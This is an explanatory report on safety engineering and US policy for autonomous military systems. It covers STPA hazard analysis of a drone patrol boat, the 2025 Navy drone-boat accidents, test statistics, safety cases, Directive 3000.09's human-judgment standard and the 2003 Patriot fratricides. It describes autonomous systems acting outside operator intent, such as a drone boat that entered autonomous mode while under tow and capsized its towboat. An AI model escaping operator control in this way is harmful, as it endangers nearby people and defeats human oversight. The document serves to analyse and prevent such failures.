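System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, deals with accidents in which every part may work as designed. The IMO code lists the STPA handbook among suitable methods for assessing risk. The team first names the losses it wants to prevent, such as injuries, collisions and the capture of the boat. It then draws a diagram of who or what controls the boat, showing the commands sent and the information returned. For each command, the team asks when it would be unsafe to give the command, withhold it, give it at the wrong time, or continue it for too long or end it too soon.

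| Command | Unsafe if withheld | Unsafe if given | Unsafe if mistimed | Unsafe if held too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to a point | The boat stays in the path of a ferry | The route crosses a group of swimmers | The boat carries out an old order after the link returns | The boat keeps up its speed as fog closes in |
| Follow a vessel | An intruder reaches the harbour | The vessel is a lifeboat that needs room | The vessel has gone, and the boat follows another | The pursuit continues into foreign waters |
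| Stop | The boat runs down a diver | The boat stops in front of a tanker | The order arrives after the collision | The boat drifts onto rocks |

The team then works out how each unsafe command could come about. For example, the boat could act on an old order in the following way. At 14:00 the operator orders the boat to go to a buoy at 25 knots, but the link fails before the message arrives. The operator sees no response and assumes the order is lost. Some minutes later, a rescue crew starts lifting a diver out of the water beside the buoy. At 14:12 the link returns, the transmitter resends the stored order, and the boat sets off towards the diver at full speed.

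No component broke. The transmitter did what the FMEA remedy required, and the boat carried out a genuine order from its own operator. A team doing an FMEA could have found the hazard by listing late delivery of a message as a way for the radio to fail. But the remedy for lost messages created the hazard, and a team that examines one part at a time has little reason to check how that remedy affects steering.

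### One unsafe command becomes a requirement

The old order conflicts with both principles. A boat that drives at a diver isn't reliable, and one that acts on an instruction its operator has forgotten isn't governable. The team writes three linked requirements:

- The boat carries out a movement order only if the operator sent it within the last five seconds and after the most recent loss of the link.
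- When the link returns, the boat continues what it was safely doing until the operator has received its position and surroundings and sends a new order.
- The boat reports every order it rejects, and starts to carry out a valid one within two seconds.

The five-second limit is based on the speed of the boats. Two vessels heading towards each other at 25 knots each get about 130 metres closer in that time, and the sailors on the team have to decide whether the operator can allow for that distance. Without the third requirement, a boat could meet the first by rejecting every order, since it would then never obey an old one. The reports matter because an operator who doesn't know an order was rejected may believe the boat is on its way.

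The boat may misjudge the age of an order because it normally takes the time from navigation satellites, and the jamming that cut the link may also have left its clock wrong. A better design adds a check that doesn't depend on the clock: each time the link returns, the boat transmits a new random number and accepts only orders that contain it. Orders sent before the break can't contain the new number, even if an enemy recorded them and replays them later. A digital signature prevents the enemy from forging new orders.

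In the test, the team cuts the link while an order is in transit and restores it after one second to two hours. The team repeats this with duplicated messages, messages in the wrong order, a boat clock that is a minute slow and jammed satellite signals. Each time, the team moves a dummy vessel onto the old route before restoring the link. The boat passes if it obeys no old orders, reports each rejection and responds to a fresh order within two seconds. Testers also need the boat's records, because a boat that never received the old order would seem to pass. The IMO code calls for at least 30 days of stored data, with enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions.

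### The drone-boat accidents of 2025

Two US Navy accidents in the summer of 2025 show how such commands go wrong. In June, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention. In July, a drone boat stalled during a test off California. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, another drone boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and reported on both accidents that August, in a story Dawn republished as *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025).

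Reuters attributed both accidents to a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. Its source was one anonymous person with direct knowledge. The Navy and the two boat makers, Saronic and BlackSea, declined to comment.

There is better evidence about the June accident. A Navy spokesperson said that a preliminary investigation pointed to "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), gives a fuller account. Someone on the dock accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock keeping the drone out of autonomous mode. In that mode, the software had to keep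 the boat 80 metres from every other object. The drone sped off while still tied to the towboat, whose captain could not take control of it. After the towboat capsized, the drone turned back towards him, for reasons that remain unclear, and another captain put his own boat between them. L3Harris, which made the autonomy software, said the person who sent the message did not work for the company.

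The 80-metre rule is sensible at sea, but a boat on a shorter tow line cannot follow it. The software may therefore have met its specification in a situation its designers hadn't included in the envelope. An FMEA might have listed an accidental release of the lock, but predicting the consequences would have required examining the whole operation, including the tow.

The patrol boat's rule against old orders wouldn't have helped, because the mistaken message was recent. In STPA terms, giving the "enable autonomy" command was itself unsafe while the boat was under tow. A team using STPA beforehand would have found this hazard only if someone had remembered that boats are towed out of harbour, which is a good reason to include a towboat captain on the team.

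The Navy's test programme added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently. Both changes address the cause, and the display gives people nearby information they had lacked. Neither lets a towboat captain override the drone, so the patrol boat's team would add a portable stop control and a tow line that the captain can release at once.

### Why stopping is not always safe

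Stopping the patrol boat whenever anything goes wrong, as an engineer might want, can be dangerous because a stopped boat can't get out of the way. Video of the July collision shows an immobile boat adrift and another approaching from starboard at high speed, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025). Wind and current can also push a stopped boat onto rocks or into a shipping lane, and a small hull low in the water is hard for a tanker's crew to see. In wartime, an enemy can also tow the boat away and study it.

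The alternative is graceful degradation. The IMO code has useful terms for this. It separates the envelope of the whole ship from the design domain of each system on board. If fog blinds the cameras but the boat can still patrol slowly by radar, the cameras have left their design domain while the ship remains within its envelope. IMO calls this a degraded state. If the ship can't stay within its envelope, it enters a fallback state that its designers have planned and tested. If that fails too, the people responsible follow a contingency plan. Depending on the risk, the ship may need more than one independent fallback at any time.

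| What the boat loses | What it still does |
|---|---|
| Cameras | Slows to 8 knots, steers by radar and gives up any pursuit |
| Satellite navigation | Fixes its position from the radar outline of the coast and moves to open water |
| Radio link | Leaves the shipping lane and circles in an agreed waiting area |
| Propulsion | Anchors, shows warning lights and broadcasts its position |

This changes the requirement. The first version might have been "after any fault, the boat stops within 100 metres". The new one could be "after losing its cameras, satellite navigation or radio link, the boat leaves the shipping lane within ten minutes at no more than 8 knots, and keeps 100 metres from other vessels". Stopping is still the right response when a swimmer is directly ahead, so the requirement has to cover that case and specify what the boat does afterwards.

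The new requirement takes more testing. Each reduced mode needs its own limits, and failures can occur together. Five systems that can each work or fail give 32 combinations, including one in which everything works. The right fallback also depends on the mission, since the lights that protect a drifting boat in peacetime reveal it to an enemy in war. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, lists the general problem of designing systems that degrade gracefully among the open questions.

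### How many clean trials are enough

The team needs a failure rate for some of its requirements. Suppose the navy wants fewer than one patrol in 1,000 to end in a collision or grounding. The boat completes several trial patrols without a failure, and the team asks how high the boat's true failure rate could still be.

If the boat fails with probability p on each patrol, and the patrols are independent, the chance of n clean patrols in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The team looks for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, because a boat with a higher failure rate would have been unlikely to complete the trials without a failure. Solving (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05 gives p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 30 clean patrols, the team can therefore conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the boat fails on fewer than about one patrol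 in ten, and after 300, on fewer than about one in 100. To show that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000, the team would need 2,995 clean patrols by the exact calculation.

If a patrol lasts eight hours, one boat would need 2.7 years of continuous running to complete 2,995 patrols, and ten boats would need 100 days. A single failure during the trials raises the number required to about 4,740. Even a boat ten times better than required, with a true failure rate of one in 10,000, has about a one-in-four chance of failing the test because of at least one failure in 2,995 patrols. The target of one in 1,000 is also modest. Ten boats making three patrols a day each would complete almost 11,000 a year and, at that rate, have about 11 accidents.

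The arithmetic also assumes that the trials resemble the boat's later service. Suppose the team runs all 2,995 patrols in calm water, but a fifth of real patrols take place in rough seas. There, spray causes the vision model to make errors, and the boat fails one time in 20. Because of this distribution shift, the overall failure rate is at least one in 100, ten times the supposed limit, even though the team calculated correctly. Including rough water in the trials helps, but 600 clean trials there support a limit of only about one in 200 for those conditions. Showing that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 in each of five sea conditions would take 14,975 clean patrols.

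A new job can invalidate old trials in the same way. Manson writes that in 2025 the creators of the Pentagon's drone programme were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an unmanned vessel. Barrett (2026) reported in *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* that in July 2026 the Navy confirmed the first such exercise for the type of boat that had capsized the towboat. Thousands of incident-free patrols without weapons would provide almost no evidence about whether a boat can safely take part in a live-fire exercise.

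Software updates cause a similar difficulty because, strictly, the count of clean trials restarts with each version. The IMO code calls for another survey after major software changes. But Sofia and colleagues want military software updated within weeks and AI models within hours, because an enemy changes tactics that fast. A navy cannot repeat 2,995 sea patrols that quickly. Simulation can cover far more cases, but the workshop report warns that simulated tests may have little relevance to real conditions, and that engineers lack good measures of how much a set of tests covers.

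An adversary violates the assumption more thoroughly than weather does. Suppose a certain pattern on a hull makes the vision model overlook the vessel, and the boat would meet this pattern by chance once in a million patrols. Then 2,995 trials would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of revealing it. As with the misread road sign, an enemy who finds the pattern will use it everywhere. The failures won't be independent either, because all ten patrol boats run the same model. More random patrols would barely help. The team needs testers who attack the boat deliberately, but their results can't be converted into a failure rate, because nobody can count the attacks the testers haven't thought of.

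### What a safety case adds

By now the team has an envelope, two hazard analyses, requirements and test results. A safety case connects them in a structured argument that the boat is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. Its main claim might be that the boat is safe enough to patrol the harbour approaches, unarmed, within its envelope. This rests on smaller claims, each with its own evidence, that the team has found the important hazards, that the boat meets the requirement on old orders, that it detects when it is leaving its envelope, and that the operators know what to do when that happens.

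Writing the argument out like this exposes gaps that can be missed when it is spread across separate documents. If the claim covers waves of up to 1.25 metres and the trials took place in flat water, a reviewer can see that the trials don't support the claim for waves of that height. The safety case also shows what to check again after a change. For example, a new radio affects the claim about old orders but probably not the one about rough seas.

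A safety case can also be well organised and still mislead the people who wrote it. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. The best protection is an independent reviewer assigned to look for reasons the safety claim might be false.

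### Whether the methods suit learned models

Engineers developed most of these methods for machines and software whose behaviour their designers could state in advance. Khlaaf thinks that several of them fail for learned models. The design of a learned model determines how it learns but not what it learns, so engineers can learn less about its behaviour by inspecting the design. Techniques that give confidence in ordinary software, such as formal proof and comprehensive testing, don't work well for these models, and nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a new kind of failure. Khlaaf's paper still recommends operational design domains and the US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, and treats STPA and safety cases as necessary additions.

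Sofia and colleagues are more optimistic about civilian methods, if researchers test them under jamming and attack. The IMO in effect agrees, since its code applies the same principles to all software on a ship, whether or not it learned its behaviour from data.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the methods do different jobs. FMEA still works for the patrol boat's radio and steering, and it at least produces a list of mistakes the vision model could make. STPA needs no failure rate. Analysts using it assume the model may produce an unsafe command and look for ways to limit the damage. On the boat, a simple monitor could cut the speed whenever radar shows an object close ahead, whatever the vision model reports. This technique is called run-time assurance.

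The main disagreement is about probability. Khlaaf considers it infeasible to measure the safety of software as if its failures were random. A counterargument is that even if a fault is always present, the situations that trigger it arrive at random, so a failure rate is still meaningful and the 3/n rule works for a learned model as well as for any other system. This argument is convincing for a ferry, whose situations depend on weather and traffic, but much weaker for a patrol boat in wartime, because an enemy chooses many of the situations the boat will meet.

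## Pentagon Directive 3000.09: human judgment written into weapons policy

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, would not apply to the unarmed patrol boat in the last section, but it would if the US Navy owned the boat and gave it missiles. The Department of Defense issued the directive in November 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. It covers armed systems that select targets or home in on them by themselves. It excludes cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers all the way to the target, and systems that aren't weapons, such as the convoy planner.

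The directive repeats the five AI principles of 2020 and requires weapons that use AI to follow them. It also sets design requirements, names the officials who must approve certain weapons, and lists what they have to check. The under secretary for research and engineering must oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and work with the CDAO on "concrete, testable requirements" for the principles, but the directive itself contains no error rate. It is more specific than a principle like "governable", though each weapon still needs its own requirements.

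### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" "a flexible term". According to that paper, the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of one weapon. A ship's crew facing twenty incoming missiles can't assess each one separately, while a crew looking for a launcher hidden near a village may have an hour to think.

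Judgment is also a looser standard than control. The Congressional Research Service interprets it as requiring people to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and to determine that the use is lawful and within the rules of engagement, but not to steer the weapon by hand. A commander might meet the standard by studying an area, confirming that civilians have left, and launching a weapon that finds its own targets there. But a commander who doesn't know what the weapon is likely to attack hasn't exercised real judgment. The standard therefore depends on the directive's lesser-known rules about testing, training and controls.

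US policy does not ban autonomous weapons, although news reports often suggest that it does. The 2023 directive allows weapons that select and engage targets with nobody in the loop, though it requires senior officials to approve most of them first. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official who said in June 2026 that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", but the text contains no such rule.

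### Testing, controls and unintended engagements

The testing rules apply to semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones, whichever procurement route the Pentagon uses. Testers must establish that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. They must also look for unanticipated behaviour. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander and operator intend, or else break off or get the operator's input before continuing. If the weapon uses AI, testers must confirm that maintainers can reprogram it quickly with new data, because mistakes that didn't show up in trials may appear in the first weeks of a war.

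Testing continues after a weapon enters service. Each software change requires checks that the critical safety features still work, and each new operating state, such as a mode for firing while the radio link is down, needs its own tests. A change in how the weapon moves from one state to another may require testing the whole system again. In the towing accident of June 2025, the drone boat became dangerous during a transition between states, when a stray message let it enter autonomous mode at the wrong moment.

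The controls must make clear to a trained operator which actions the operator has to take and which the weapon will take by itself. They must also show the weapon's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

All this serves the directive's stated purpose, which is to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The directive defines failure broadly enough to include operator mistakes, jamming, decoys and hacking, so a contractor can't argue that a weapon worked properly until the enemy interfered. "Minimise" has a narrower meaning than usual. It means reducing the risk to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job, and not "the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". This is reasonable for a weapon that protects people, but somebody still has to decide what is acceptable. For a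 missile-armed patrol boat, the answers might look like this (the figures are illustrative):

| Rule in the directive | Possible requirement for the armed boat |
|---|---|
| Finish the attack within the intended time and area | A missile destroys itself if it has hit nothing after 8 minutes or is about to leave a 5-kilometre circle |
| Withstand realistic countermeasures | Under jamming and among decoys, fewer than 1 attack in 500 goes towards a vessel outside the permitted types |
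| Show what the weapon will do | At least 19 of 20 trained operators can tell within five seconds whether the boat may fire without asking |
| Provide clear procedures for switching off | While the link works, an operator can make the launcher safe with two actions |
| Preserve safety features after changes | Each software version passes the full set of "do not fire" tests before any boat loads it |

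### An armed patrol boat in the flowchart

Suppose the Navy fits the patrol boat with eight small missiles and sends it 60 kilometres offshore to destroy enemy drone boats. Jamming often cuts the radio link there, so once an operator has activated the launcher, the boat selects targets and fires by itself. The directive has a flowchart of four questions for such a proposal. The weapon goes through ordinary procurement if any answer is "yes" and to senior review if all four are "no".

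- Has an earlier senior review covered the weapon, or will the Navy use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon? No. Nobody has reviewed the armed boat, and it selects its own targets. Even an earlier approval would not count if the software, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures had since changed substantially.
- Does it defend crewed platforms or staffed installations against sudden or massed attacks, firing only at materiel (equipment) while an operator supervises? No. The boat is hunting, and when the link is down nobody can intervene.
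- Does it defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again under supervision and only against materiel? No. The boat could protect itself in this way, but its mission is to attack.
- Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, as a jammer does? No, because it fires missiles.

The boat therefore needs senior approval. With the same hull, missiles and vision model, other missions would lead to other answers.

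| Use of the missiles | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An operator selects every target | No | The boat is semi-autonomous, provided it has no mode intended for autonomous attack |
| The boat fires by itself at drone boats swarming towards a naval base, while an operator watches and can stop it | No | It defends a staffed installation under supervision |
| The boat fires by itself at drones attacking it, while an operator watches and can stop it | No | It defends an uncrewed vessel under supervision |
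| The boat fires by itself at divers approaching the base, while an operator watches and can stop it | Yes | The exemptions for defence cover attacks on materiel, not on people |
| The boat searches the open sea and fires by itself | Yes | No exemption applies |

The distinction between people and materiel protects people less than it seems to. On a plain reading, a crewed speedboat is still materiel, so a weapon that attacks it can qualify for the exemption even if it kills everyone on board.

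### Two reviews and a waiver

The Navy would have to pass one review before formal development and another before fielding the boat, or putting it into operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking US military officer, take part in both. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and the CDAO advises them.

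At the first review, the officials check that the design leaves room for human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to non-targets, which for this boat would include fishing vessels. They also want a preliminary legal review and test plans that are strict enough given the harm an unintended engagement could cause.

Before fielding the system, the Navy must show the officials that operators can exercise judgment with the actual controls and training, and that programmers can correct unwanted behaviour fast enough. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use that could cause failures, and the lawyers must have completed their review. The early review is valuable because redesigning a boat that cannot recall its missiles is much cheaper on paper than after the Navy has built forty.

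In cases of urgent military need, any of these officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior reviews. The rules on testing, the standard of human judgment and each service's duty to conduct a legal review still apply. But under a waiver, the senior officials who would have noticed poor testing no longer review the system. A law passed for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

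Outsiders know little about how the reviews work in practice. In 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed a senior review, according to Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon of the relevant kind, or perhaps the exemptions had covered every proposal. In 2023 a Pentagon official declined to say whether any weapon had been through a review. Congress now requires an annual report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, but the report goes to the defence committees.

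### A drone that could act alone

The flowchart gives clear answers only if its definitions are clear. Anduril, an American arms company, makes the Altius 600 and 700 drones, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a group. The company has marketed them with an operator "on the loop", meaning someone who supervises and can intervene, which would make them autonomous weapons under the directive. But according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator still makes the final decision to attack or abort, and drones used that way are semi-autonomous.

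The directive permits this classification because the exemption depends on intention. A semi-autonomous weapon may be capable of acting autonomously, as long as it has no mode in which the department intends it to do so. The rule is sensible because it spares many ordinary homing missiles from senior review, even though they will attack whatever they find if someone fires them without choosing a target.

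The drawback is that a software setting or a standing order may be the only difference between an exempt drone and one that needs approval. The directive forbids commanders from using a weapon outside its exemption without specific approval, but a unit whose drones keep losing their link mid-attack will be tempted to change the setting. Engineers can make the order harder to break, for example by designing the drone to require a fresh code from the operator for each attack and to let only a signed software release from outside the unit remove that requirement. Testers can't check whether a unit will follow an order, but they could try to defeat this lock.

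### An operator who approves a group

A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular tank formation. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. May the drones search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation?

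Under the directive, a general class of targets or a particular model of tank isn't a specific target group, so an operator can't approve "any tank of this type in the valley" and call the swarm semi-autonomous. But the directive doesn't specify how long a group still counts as the same group after it splits up.

The directive counts a "fire and forget" missile, which finds its target after launch, as semi-autonomous if the operators' procedures make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets will be in view when the seeker switches on. By this reasoning, the swarm might still count as semi-autonomous if no other tanks could have entered the area, which is difficult to know after 20 minutes of fighting. If other vehicles may have arrived, the swarm is choosing its own targets and should have gone through senior review before anyone fielded it for such attacks. Just Security adds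 that if the attack turned out to be unlawful, it is unclear whether or how the commander who approved the original formation would be responsible.

Engineers could avoid much of this argument by making each approval expire under set conditions. It might lapse after ten minutes, or as soon as the drones stop tracking the operator's chosen vehicles continuously. The drones would then have to get new approval or turn back, as the directive already requires of any weapon that can't complete an attack as intended. Under heavy jamming, many would turn back, and the brigade would miss some legitimate targets.

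### A chain of software that selects together

Suppose one program combines radar data with drone video, another ranks the vehicles it finds, and a third sends a drone to each of the top ten. Each drone attacks only the coordinates it receives. Together, the programs select and engage targets without a person choosing any of them, even though no single program does both.

CSIS argues that the Pentagon still thinks of an autonomous weapon as the hardware that flies, even though the software commanding that hardware increasingly makes the decision to kill. Its proposed definition covers any "agent" that selects and engages targets by itself, whether it is built into a munition or runs as software.

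The present wording arguably covers the chain already, because a weapon is semi-autonomous only if an operator selected the target. But procurement offices usually buy and assess products one at a time. The office that buys the drone can assume that a person will supply the coordinates, and the office that buys the ranking program can say it isn't a weapon, which puts it outside the directive. The chain as a whole can therefore escape review even if both offices fill in their forms honestly.

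CSIS's proposal would close the gap, but it would also cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which might include a program that only forecasts the weather over a target. Reviewers could instead follow the whole path from sensor to shot and check where a person selects the target. If no person does, they would treat the chain as one autonomous weapon. This test is still weak when a person formally approves a long list of targets in a few seconds. Just Security finds a similar gap for "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan and carry out several steps of an operation, because it isn't clear where such agents fit in the directive's categories.

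### Flexible judgment or meaningful control

Human Rights Watch objects to more than the definitions. In 2023 it said the directive does not make clear what level of human judgment is appropriate or who decides. It wants the United States to ban weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without "meaningful human control", ban autonomous weapons that target people, and require meaningful human control over all other autonomous weapons. The directive bans nothing outright, so senior officials could approve an autonomous weapon that targets people, and a waiver could exempt it from their review.

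The organisation prefers "control" because the word covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. The 2023 revision removed the word in several places, including in a reference to losing control of a weapon to unauthorised parties. A Pentagon official explained that the word had led people to ask how "control" differed from "judgment". Removing the reference to unauthorised parties seems to have little practical effect, since the revised text still requires protection against interference by them.

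Human Rights Watch is only partly right to fear that the 2023 definition of an unintended engagement no longer counts harm to civilians from damaged infrastructure. The 2012 text defined such an engagement as force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target, and the 2023 text changed this to force "against" such people or objects. But the new definition expressly includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage, so it covers some harm to people who were not targeted, though how much again depends on what officials find acceptable.

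The United States holds that the necessary human judgment depends on the weapon and its use, so any single fixed level will be wrong for many weapons. A ship could not survive a massed missile attack if a person had to approve every shot, but a rule loose enough for the ship would be too weak for a drone that searches a town for an hour. The US government also argued in 2018 that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. If so, requiring manual control everywhere might lead to more civilian deaths. Just Security also notes that "meaningful" control is no easier to measure than "appropriate" judgment.

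These are good arguments against a requirement to approve every shot, but Human Rights Watch doesn't demand one. It concedes that the exemption for defence against massed attacks on materiel may be legitimate. The two sides disagree mainly about whether there should be a minimum requirement that no official can waive. A government could forbid autonomous attacks on people and still judge everything else case by case. The strongest objection to such a ban is that it might rule out a weapon that would make fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers. Answering it would take evidence from realistic tests, whose results are seldom public.

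Because the standard is flexible, someone also needs to write down the level of human judgment chosen for each weapon. Otherwise, "appropriate" can come to mean whatever the unit did. For the armed boat, the Navy might record that an officer must study the search area in the hour before activation, confirm that no civilian vessels are there, and renew the decision every 30 minutes. A reviewer can then check whether those conditions are sensible and whether crews follow them.

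### The overdue revision

The White House ordered an update of the directive on 5 June 2026, in NSPM-11. The Secretary of War had 90 days, until 3 September, to complete it and must review the text every year after that. In early December, the latest public version was still the one from January 2023. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have finished an update without publishing it. By law it must notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days, but the law doesn't require it to tell the public.

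The order leaves the direction of the revision open. The new text has to respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy, which calls for both "rigorous" testing and "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The Pentagon could satisfy the order by clarifying the definitions, as Just Security recommends, or by exempting more weapons from senior review.

Annual reviews could keep the directive current. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date within six months. But many weapons take longer than a year to develop, so a boat might pass its first review under one version of the directive and face its second under another. Michael Horowitz, the former official responsible for updating the directive in 2022, said it was written to adapt to new technologies. He was not very worried about the revision because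 he trusts the armed forces to want weapons that work reliably.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, was less confident. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked six questions and requested answers by 26 June. He wanted to know:

- how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire that results from AI targeting recommendations
- whether the Pentagon had assessed if adversaries want to use incidents with autonomous weapons to undermine US access to allied territory
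- how it was balancing rapid adoption against manipulation meant to cause friendly fire or civilian harm
- what protects civilians in countries that host US forces
- whether, and how often, it briefs allies about autonomous weapons on or crossing their territory
- which staff deal with civilian harm, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon's drone organisation, has any of its own

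The questions about adversaries cover a failure that ordinary testing could miss. An enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting civilians in an allied country, hoping the allied government would then close the US bases there. Gallego had received no reply when NOTUS spoke to him the following week.

### The Senate's attempt to define the standard

Congress could settle some of these questions by law. In June 2026 the Senate's armed services committee put rules for autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft largely follows a bill by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. Senator Mark Kelly contributed a provision on "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force, according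 to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026).

The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds properties an inspector could check for. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, give people a way to intervene or end an attack, and include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. They would also have to give operators monitoring data and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The draft would write the directive's review process into law, create a central record of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

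These provisions would make the standard easier to test, though NOTUS points out that the bill still doesn't specify what the required judgment involves. They would also be difficult to apply to the armed patrol boat, because an operator can't supervise it or take manual control when jamming has cut the link, and jamming is the reason the Navy wanted autonomy. A strict reading of the draft might rule the boat out, although the same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. Under a looser reading, a link that works in good conditions might be enough. The draft also relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work against adaptive enemies, while the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

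On 14 July a vote to open debate on the bill failed in the full Senate, 50 to 46, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House passed its own version on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on both versions, and the House released a text the same day. The two chambers had still not resolved all their differences, according to the headline of Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026).

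It was therefore still undecided whether the committee's rules would become law. The research and testing part of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists a section on "operational autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels" but no general section on autonomous weapons. This doesn't prove that negotiators dropped the rules, since a defence bill can place them under another title. Until a final bill becomes law, the directive's standard remains departmental policy, which the Pentagon can change by itself.

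### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September, while the directive's revision was overdue, Hegseth announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command for the weapons the directive governs. The command is meant to deal with a procurement system that can't keep up with technological change, according to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026). CSIS reports that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had already begun in late 2025 with $225 million, and that the budget request for fiscal year 2027 was about $54 billion, some 240 times as much.

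Under an internal memo of 30 November, the Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander for the Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027 and to have the command ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. A new combatant command needs authority from Congress, and Breaking Defense (2026) reported in June that the Senate committee's draft would have created one for autonomous systems. If Congress does not pass legislation, the memo provides for Hegseth to delegate the powers he already has.

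The memo describes the command's mission as building cheap uncrewed systems rapidly and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying the enemy's equipment with something that costs less. The mission as Vincent quotes it doesn't mention testing or human judgment, but mission statements rarely list safeguards, and the directive applies anyway. Speed can help safety if programmers correct a dangerous fault in days instead of months. But the schedule also creates pressure to shorten the slowest steps, which for an autonomous weapon are likely to include realistic trials and the two senior reviews.

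The planned command also fits awkwardly into the directive's division of labour. In the 2023 text, the military services design and test weapons and arrange the legal reviews, while combatant commanders must use the weapons only as tested and approved. The new command is supposed to be a combatant command with "service-like authorities", so it might both develop a weapon and decide to use it. US Special Operations Command already has both sets of duties under the directive. But in the new command, officers who need the drones by October would then be responsible for finding problems that could delay them, unless the revised directive gives the testing to someone else.

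## Patriot missile batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003

Directive 3000.09 usually exempts weapons like the US Army's Patriot from senior review, because they fire at incoming missiles to protect troops and bases while a crew supervises. That supervision failed twice during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, nine years before the first version of the directive. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing its pilot and navigator, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

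The batteries did well at their main job of stopping ballistic missiles. They engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense. The board also examined a third accident, in which a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it, hurting nobody. The battery's radar had locked on to the pilot's F-16 first, according to *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024).

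### A mode borrowed from nuclear missile defence

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system the Army deployed in the early 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley is an Army psychologist who began studying Patriot in the late 1970s.

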